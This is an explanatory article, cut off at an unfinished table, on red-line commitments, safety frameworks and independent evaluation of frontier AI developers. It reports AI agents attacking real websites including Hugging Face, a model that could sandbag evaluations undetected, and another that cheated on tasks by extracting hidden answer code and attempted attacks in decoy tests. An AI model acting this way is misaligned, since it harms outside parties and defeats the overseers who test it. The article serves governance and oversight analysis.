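# Red-Line Commitments and Third-Party Evaluation of AI Developers: Voluntary and Mandatory Schemes

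## Background: what is asked of AI developers, and when a scheme counts as voluntary

A few companies, which AI policy writers call frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers, campaigners and a growing number of governments want these companies to commit to limits they will not cross and to let outsiders check their models and safety practices.

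A red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, be able to do or be used for, which holds whatever the benefit of crossing it. A red-line commitment is a developer's promise to stop, withhold or withdraw a model that reaches that limit. For example, a developer might promise never to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, however profitable the release would be. Sixteen companies promised something close to this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below thresholds that the companies themselves would define.

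A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. It is usually less strict than a red line, because a model can pass it and still go on sale with those safeguards. Developers set out their thresholds, the risks they test for and their planned responses in a published policy called a safety framework.

Third-party evaluation is testing or review of a developer's models or practices by an organisation that the developer neither owns nor governs. In its simplest form, an outside team gets a model before release, tries to make it do dangerous things, and writes up the results. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, do this work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit the two with finding safety problems that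 developers fixed before release. In the autumn of 2026, the debate shifted to a more demanding version, in which an embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff.

The parties also negotiate over editorial control and redaction. Editorial control is the power to decide what an evaluation report contains and whether it is published. Redaction is the removal of confidential passages before publication. A developer that can redact freely has considerable editorial control, even if the contract calls it something else.

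### Evaluation, verification and audit

Journalists and officials often treat these words as interchangeable. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, for instance, introduces evaluators as people who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". Brundage and colleagues distinguish between the words, and the differences affect how much anyone can learn from a clean result.

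Suppose a developer announces a new model, reports how much computing power went into training it, and says that it followed its safety framework throughout. An outside team that measures how well the model breaks into a practice network is evaluating the model. A team that checks the computing figure against the company's records is verifying a claim. An audit is broader than either, because the auditor uses non-public information to examine records, systems and staff for evidence that the company meets a standard, which may be its own framework, an industry norm or a law. Audits normally include both evaluation and verification, but a team can do either without conducting an audit.

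A model can do well in an evaluation even if its developer guards the model files badly or uses riskier models internally than any it sells. Someone has to examine the organisation to catch these problems. Such an audit needs a standard worth checking against, which Brundage and colleagues make a precondition of their proposal. If the company wrote the standard, a clean audit shows only that it kept commitments it chose for itself.

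They also define the frontier by ability, counting any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers prefer measures that are easier to check, such as computing power or revenue, so the same company can be a frontier developer in one document and not in another.

### How the subject reached heads of government

AI companies made their first joint promise in July 2023, when seven of them agreed a list of commitments with the White House. The September 2023 version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has eight items, the first of which is internal and external red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, as ministers later told the UK Parliament. A summit in Seoul followed in May 2024. In September 2025, during the UN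 General Assembly, scientists, Nobel laureates and former heads of state launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree international red lines by the end of 2026. On 6 July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

Mostly specialists followed this subject until the summer of 2026. That year several AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps without constant supervision, attacked real business and government websites while developers were testing their ability to hack. The best-known case came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. They had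 two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

In September, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with the same access as an employee, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Six days later, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations set out terms for such arrangements, including full editorial control for the evaluators, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). At the end of the month, President Trump and six companies reached an accord on internal controls and independent audits.

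Presidents and prime ministers had clear reasons to take an interest. Until then, laboratories had measured and reported dangerous capabilities, and politicians could leave the matter to the technical institutes. Now companies' systems had attacked outsiders who had no part in any test, including governments, and the harm had come from internal testing that nobody outside could watch. Executives had also stopped sounding reassuring. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement in favour of independent evaluation, and on 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a remote meeting on the subject that the British and Japanese prime ministers joined.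 The incidents sped up a debate that had already begun. Illinois legislators had passed their audit law before the Hugging Face attack. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) points out that talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test models grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and were under way before the September alarm.

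### From a pledge to a licence

A scheme is voluntary if a developer may join, change or leave it without legal penalty, and mandatory if a law imposes it and punishes failure to comply. Most real arrangements fall between the two. Where an arrangement falls depends partly on who can change its terms and what the consequences of a breach are.

The White House list of 2023 is only a pledge. The companies meant it to stand until regulation on the same issues came into force, and a company that broke it risked embarrassment. Politicians still favor such pledges. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories of the September accord and describes the framework as self-regulatory. Seven companies joined Macron's Paris Call in November, and *International security of the AI* (Libnanews,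 2026) notes that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. In early December, several developers signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting King Charles III had invited them to (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

On 3 December 2026, the accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the pledge easier to check, but the accord sets no legal penalty for missing them.

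A published policy is firmer because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with it. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' frameworks and found that each sets conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards prove insufficient. But the developer still writes the policy and may change it. The Seoul signatories explicitly reserved that freedom by stating that their approaches "may evolve in the future", a caveat that ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* noted at the time.

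The next kind of commitment is a contract with an evaluator, which is more binding than a pledge because each side can hold the other to it. But the public is not a party to the contract, and it contains only terms the developer will accept. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones reported that Apollo gets four months inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds that include security risk and intellectual property. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the agreements fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September.

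The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet those duties. Companies may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but they must then satisfy the Act by other means. Arrangements like this, in which private bodies set or check standards under powers or oversight given by law, are called co-regulation. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a similar arrangement, with a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision.

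California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, goes further and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they still choose much of what it contains. New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois modeled its own law on both and added an audit that neither requires. Under the Illinois law, frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must have an independent outside firm check once a year whether they comply. That duty starts only on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

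Licensing is the strictest kind of scheme. A company may not sell a medicine, for example, until a regulator approves it. China comes closest to licensing AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require many public-facing services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The United States has no standing licence requirement for models, but it had something like one for eighteen days in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the government put both under export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality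 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June.

Because the order came three days after release, it worked more like a product recall than a drug approval. Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The bill would also stop short of a licence, which would make developers wait for permission to release a model. The federal government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval.

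### When a promise becomes enforceable

A promise that no law required can gain legal force once a company makes it publicly. The best-known route is consumer-protection law. US federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a false public assurance as a possible deception. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, the Commission alleged that GeoCities, a web-hosting company, had misrepresented what it did with users' personal data. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that advertises safety tests on every model and then skips them. It is much harder to apply to a promise to "work toward" something, or to a policy that the developer may revise at any time. The wording of a red line therefore matters almost as much as the decision to draw one, and cautious company lawyers have a reason to keep commitments vague.

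Governments can also extract promises without passing a law. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped the licence requirement on Fable 5 in exchange for Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described these conditions as "the price of getting back online". Anthropic also pledged to give the government early access to its most capable new models before release, and spoke of working toward a "voluntary" standard for the industry. These promises are formally voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated them while its flagship product was offline. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company can in principle refuse such a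 request, but few would want to after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

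## What a red-line commitment would require of a developer

A red line can limit what people do with a model, what the model does on its own, what it is able to do, or how much risk it creates. Company statements often mix these together, but a developer needs different evidence to show that it has kept each kind of red line, and different people are in a position to notice when it has not.

### Limits on use

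A use line rules out certain applications, even if the model would be good at them. The best-known dispute over a use line began in early 2026, while Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the Pentagon would not accept any limits from a private contractor.

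When the talks broke down, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* dates the formal determination to 3 March, four days after Hegseth announced it publicly.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was invalid and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of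 Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the statute in the California case required a bad motive on the company's part, but the appeals judges held that the statute before them did not. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, when the designation still stood (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

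The appeals court's reasons are a problem for anyone drafting a use line. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The judges also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Developers enforce use lines through refusals, terms of use and updates, so Anthropic's means of keeping its promise became the grounds for treating it as a security risk. In a related argument, seventeen former national security officials wrote in a brief of 20 October that no company can keep a safety commitment if any safeguard the department dislikes can bring a designation.

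Civil-liberties lawyers object to use lines because they want privacy protected by law. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to a system in which privacy depends on "the whims of private companies" and blamed Congress for passing no safeguards of its own. This seems right, if incomplete. A use line binds only one supplier, so a customer who dislikes it can buy from another that has not drawn it. MeriTalk reported that Judge Lin described the department as "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor.

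### Limits on behaviour, capability and risk

A behaviour line covers what the system itself must never do, whoever asks. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to show how this differs from a use line. A use line would forbid the authorities to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, while a behaviour line would require an AI agent to refuse to track the neighbours' movements even when its owner asks it to improve home security. The essay also shows that some behaviours are much easier to define than others. An observer can identify the actions involved in self-replication. Power-seeking is harder to define, because a model that asks for more computing time to finish a legitimate task is also slightly increasing its power.

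The best-known list of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading AI scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, covers five things: an AI system copying or improving itself without human approval, unduly increasing its own power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks on its own, and misleading its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to do any of these. Under the statement, no system should "be able to" copy itself without approval, which is stricter than requiring that it never does so. A model that could copy itself but always declined would still cross this line, unless its developer had contained it so well that it had no opportunity to do so.

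A capability line concerns what a model could help someone do, whether or not anyone has tried. Developers favour this kind in their own policies. In the December 2025 edition of its review, METR counted capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety frameworks, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's models, a series of small steps could add up to a large increase in danger without any one of them crossing the line. The threshold also depends on who counts as a novice. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background,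 while Microsoft's framework gives a person with a science or engineering education as an example of a medium-skilled actor.

A capability line is attractive because a developer can test for it before anyone comes to harm. However, the same capabilities often have good uses, such as finding cures or repairing software, so developers are reluctant to withhold a model for its abilities alone and prefer to release it with safeguards.

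A risk line limits the likelihood and size of the harm that remains once safeguards are in place, which is closer to what people care about than capability alone. OpenAI's framework deals with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But to estimate the chance of such harm, a developer has to guess how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and how often its safeguards would fail. Nobody has good data on the number of attempts. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, have decades of records on how pumps and valves break to help them meet the very low failure probabilities that regulators demand in advance, a precedent that advocates of red lines often cite. The European Union's Code of Practice takes a middle course by requiring signatories to define their risk tiers by capability and allowing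 them to add estimates of risk.

### What the three main texts ask for

The Beijing scientists' statement is not binding, but it is the most demanding of the three main texts on red lines. Besides listing dangers, it puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that a system will not cross a line. It also calls on governments to start registering large training runs immediately, and to let companies into global markets only if an international audit finds that their home country's rules meet a common standard.

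In Seoul two months later, companies made the promises themselves. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains no list of forbidden behaviours. Each signatory was to explain how it chose its thresholds and seek input on them from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Thresholds could be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so almost any combination of the four kinds of line would satisfy the text.

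The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines that are clear, verifiable and backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms", but it does not set a fixed list. It proposes building on existing frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments so that all advanced developers answer to the same thresholds. Leaving the list open makes it easier for people who disagree about the details to sign, and lets governments negotiate the content. It also means that no developer can comply with the Call or breach it until governments agree on the lines.

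### The parts of a commitment that outsiders could check

Suppose a developer promises not to build a model that can copy itself onto outside computers. To check this promise, an outsider needs to know the limit, the measurable sign that a model has reached it, the test for that sign, the safety margin, the action that follows, the deadline for that action, who decides, and who may change the terms.

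Test results depend heavily on the testers' effort, because a model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools and more attempts. Under its framework, OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, gives them the best available supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The safety margin is needed because tests can underestimate a model's abilities and because the model may improve between tests.

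Deadlines are rare, but OpenAI has one in its monitoring rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated system that pages staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. An outsider with access to the logs could quickly check whether staff followed this rule.

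The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model applies only "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The table compares that promise and the text around it with a hypothetical commitment on self-copying.

| Part | Invented commitment on self-copying | Seoul text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No model that can copy itself to an outside computer without human help | Severe risks that each company would deem intolerable |
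| Measurable sign | The model completes two of 20 staged copying tasks | None, though it "should be possible" to assess a breach |
| Test | An outside team runs the tasks monthly during training, on a version that does not refuse | Risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Safety margin | One completed task is enough to trigger the action | Monitoring of how close a model is, with no stated distance |
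| Action | Staff stop the training run and cut the model's network access | No development or deployment |
| Deadline | 24 hours | None |
| Who decides | The outside team, whose finding the company cannot overrule | The company |
| Who may change it | The board, with 90 days' public notice, and never for a model already in training | The company, with public reasons |

The Seoul commitment is not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations "cannot" keep its risks below the thresholds. The required action is very strong, but the condition has no deadline. A company can therefore keep working on its mitigations, and on the model, without ever conceding that mitigations cannot work, and no outsider could prove it wrong.

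The signatories meant to supply the missing parts in the safety frameworks they agreed to publish by the next summit, in France. Some did so only in part. By December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The four without a development condition came from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had signed in Seoul.

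### How many clean trials are enough

Some red lines limit how often a model does something, so testing them requires statistics. For example, a developer might promise that its model will comply with a certain kind of dangerous request less than 1% of the time. If testers make n such requests and the model refuses every one, they still need to work out how strongly that result supports the promise.

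If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the testers find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance by setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

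To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the testers need about 300 trials without a failure. For 0.1% they need about 3,000, and for one in a million about three million. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the rate to roughly 1.6%, and the testers would need about 470 trials in all, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1%.

The calculation relies on assumptions that are hard to meet for an AI model. The trials must be independent, and 300 rewordings of one request may amount to little more than one trial. They must also resemble the requests the model will receive in use. The testers must recognise every failure and decide how many trials to run before they see the results. The model must also behave the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, which is already in doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the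 model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations in ways OpenAI's monitors could not detect.

Attackers cause a different problem because they search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, rather than choosing requests at random. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concludes from this that statistical error bounds are not enough. Even if only 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests, which a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget.

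Test results with no observed failures can still be informative. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built decoy tests to find out whether a model would attack the surrounding computer systems when it could not solve its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. The difference is large by any statistical measure, but six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the system card to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

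### When a scoring rule decides the result

Other red lines depend on how much a model can do, and it is often hard to decide what to count. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

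METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

A developer might promise to stop if a model's time horizon passes 40 hours. Sol is well under that limit by METR's usual method, at 11.3 hours, and far over it by the other two. With a finished model awaiting release, the developer would have an obvious reason to prefer the lower figure, and could defend the choice in good faith. The right method depends on the limit's purpose. If the limit concerns honest work, cheating should count as failure. If it concerns the damage a model could do, breaking into the test to find the answer is close to the ability people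 worry about.

A developer can avoid part of this argument by building in a margin. If the promise had been to stop when the upper end of the confidence interval reached 40 hours, Sol would have crossed the line even on the strictest scoring, so the treatment of cheating would not have mattered. But with an interval that stretches to 11,400 hours, such a rule would stop almost any strong model, so it works only with better tests than METR had. METR instead relied on judgement, using other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement.

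A measure can also fail because outsiders cannot reproduce it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so third parties cannot verify them.

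### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest published threshold to a real model, for what it said was the first time. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

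If a model reaches the Critical level, the April 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI must also protect a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release it. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

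On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models and said its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, at first limiting access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

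OpenAI can make a reasonable case that it followed its framework. The framework's instruction to halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it suspected Astra might be Critical. It isolated the model from the internet more strictly, encrypted the model files and monitored every use of the model with tools. These measures slowed its research and used a good deal of computing power.

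The weak point is the standard for safeguards. The 2025 framework left the Critical safeguards for later, and on 18 August OpenAI was still describing a revised framework as future work, although it already had the model. OpenAI therefore wrote the requirements while it was developing the model and then judged that it had met them, all within four weeks. Outsiders had no earlier text they could use to check whether the halt was too narrow or ended too soon. The test for release was also vague, since it required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In 2025, ailabwatch had already complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this wording could describe the right standard for any level of danger.

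The Critical level is a capability threshold, not a red line, since Astra passed it and still went on sale. The framework's closest equivalent to a red line is its rule against releasing a Critical model with inadequate safeguards. That is a risk line, and OpenAI decides when a model has crossed it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

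The threshold was still useful. It gave OpenAI's staff a reason to stop some work, and it gave the public a warning that the company might otherwise have kept to itself. OpenAI has since shown that it will hold a model back. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. But withholding a model at its own discretion does not show that OpenAI would do so when a rule required it.

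### Whether fixed lines are arbitrary

The usual objection to precise lines is that nobody knows where to put them, such as why a line should be at 1% rather than 2%, or 40 hours rather than 60. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds in its framework, arguing that they allow flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing.

Tests also become outdated quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. A commitment tied to the original test would already need rewriting. Developers revise their categories as well. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, and Google DeepMind updated its account of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) in April 2026 to add a new set of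 capability levels.

Much of this criticism of precise red lines is true, but it applies at least as much to vague ones. A speed limit is also arbitrary, but drivers and police can both use it because someone set the number in advance. A developer that waits to set its limits until it has a finished model and customers who want it will find good reasons why almost any limit is too strict.

The argument that commitments become outdated also applies much more to tests than to limits. The Beijing scientists' line against helping people design weapons of mass destruction makes as much sense now as it did in 2024, although the models and tests have changed greatly. A developer could keep the limit fixed and let a named outside body update the test, provided that body announced changes publicly and did not apply them to a model already under assessment. Borderline cases would remain, particularly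 for limits on behavior such as power-seeking, but the evaluators could decide them one at a time and publish the decisions as precedents.

A harder problem is that a developer can move the limit. The EU Code requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached, so a company always has a threshold ahead of it. But if the company adds a higher tier each time a model reaches the top one, it never has to stop. OpenAI's November proposal has a similar problem because its limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The company also left open how anyone would enforce them. There may be good reasons to raise a limit, but a developer whose model is just below it should not be the only one to judge them. A company also needs grounds other than better measurement to justify changing what it will do on reaching a limit, as Anthropic did in February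 2026 when it removed its pledge to pause.

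## What independent evaluation would require of a developer

Outsiders can judge whether a model has reached a red line only if its developer gives them access. Customers can test a released model, but they cannot find out what an unreleased one can do, how a released one behaves without its safeguards, or whether staff followed the company's own rules. To learn these things, an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation throughout, from agreeing on the scope to making final corrections. A developer that withholds something at any stage can weaken the result, even if everything it says is true.

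### The stages of an evaluation

The developer and the evaluator start by agreeing on what the evaluator will examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the inquiry in response to what they find, so a developer has to accept questions it cannot foresee. Auditors can write down their questions and criteria for success before they see any results, which makes it harder for either side to reinterpret an awkward finding later. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building the work around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or falsify. This gives the evaluators definite claims to test, although a developer could avoid making the claims it is least sure of.

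The evaluator then needs access to the models. The least a developer can offer is an API, a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers, which shows how a model responds to customers. To measure the model's capabilities, evaluators need a version that does not refuse requests, because refusals can hide abilities that an attacker might find a way to use. They also want to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. For the deepest tests, they need to retrain the model or inspect its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour.

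Developers already grant some of this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside teams early versions of its models, with and without safeguards, and let several teams read the models' chain of thought. Where necessary, the company also agreed not to store the testers' data. A developer that keeps an evaluator's questions could train its next model on them, and that model would then pass without being any safer.

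Evaluators need incident reports, internal risk assessments, minutes and decision logs to find out who approved a model's release and whether a warning reached them, because testing the model cannot show this. They also need to interview staff, since documents describe how a company intends to work, which may differ from what it does. Records of computing power are useful too, because a large amount of unaccounted-for computing may mean the company trained a model it never disclosed.

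Developers have good reason to worry about opening these files, which rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. Brundage and colleagues suggest using a "clean team", as companies do in mergers. The team reads the other side's secrets in a controlled environment and takes no part in decisions where it could exploit them. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, counting the missing information against the company.

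Time and computing power limit what an evaluator can conclude. By the rule of three, if a developer cuts the number of trials to a tenth and none fails, the upper bound an evaluator can put on the failure rate is ten times as high. The work also needs funding. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, though companies have given it access and free usage.

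The developer should see the evaluators' draft, because evaluators make mistakes and may have missed evidence. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors and would record its objections. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 went much further, requiring evaluators to obtain its written approval before publishing. They also treated as confidential the outputs of unreleased models, anything evaluators discovered by using those models, and the contract's own terms. An evaluator who found a serious danger before release therefore could not have warned the public without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI described its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators did publish their work after it. These terms predate the promises of autumn 2026.

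A published report should list what the evaluators did not examine, and why. If it omits that a developer refused to hand over its logs, readers will assume the logs were fine. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for other evaluators to repeat the work where feasible. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain dangerous information. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a redacted version or a summary.

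Evaluation continues after publication, because a developer may change a model or its safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold. Evaluators also need to check what the company did about their criticisms. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. In the original, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey about model use whose sample was too small and whose questions lacked detail. The updated review covered the changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. By publishing both versions with an account of the differences, METR let readers see objections they would not have known about if Anthropic had quietly corrected a draft.

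### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company rather than a single model, because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. After an audit, a developer might loosen a filter or connect its model to a new tool. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may still help when the user splits the request across several. A product can also pass its tests while the company guards its model weights badly or uses a riskier model internally. Auditors would therefore have to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making, as well as its models and the software around them.

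An audit this broad could be shallow or very thorough, so the paper uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit provides. The costs and dates in the table are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the audit cannot detect | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
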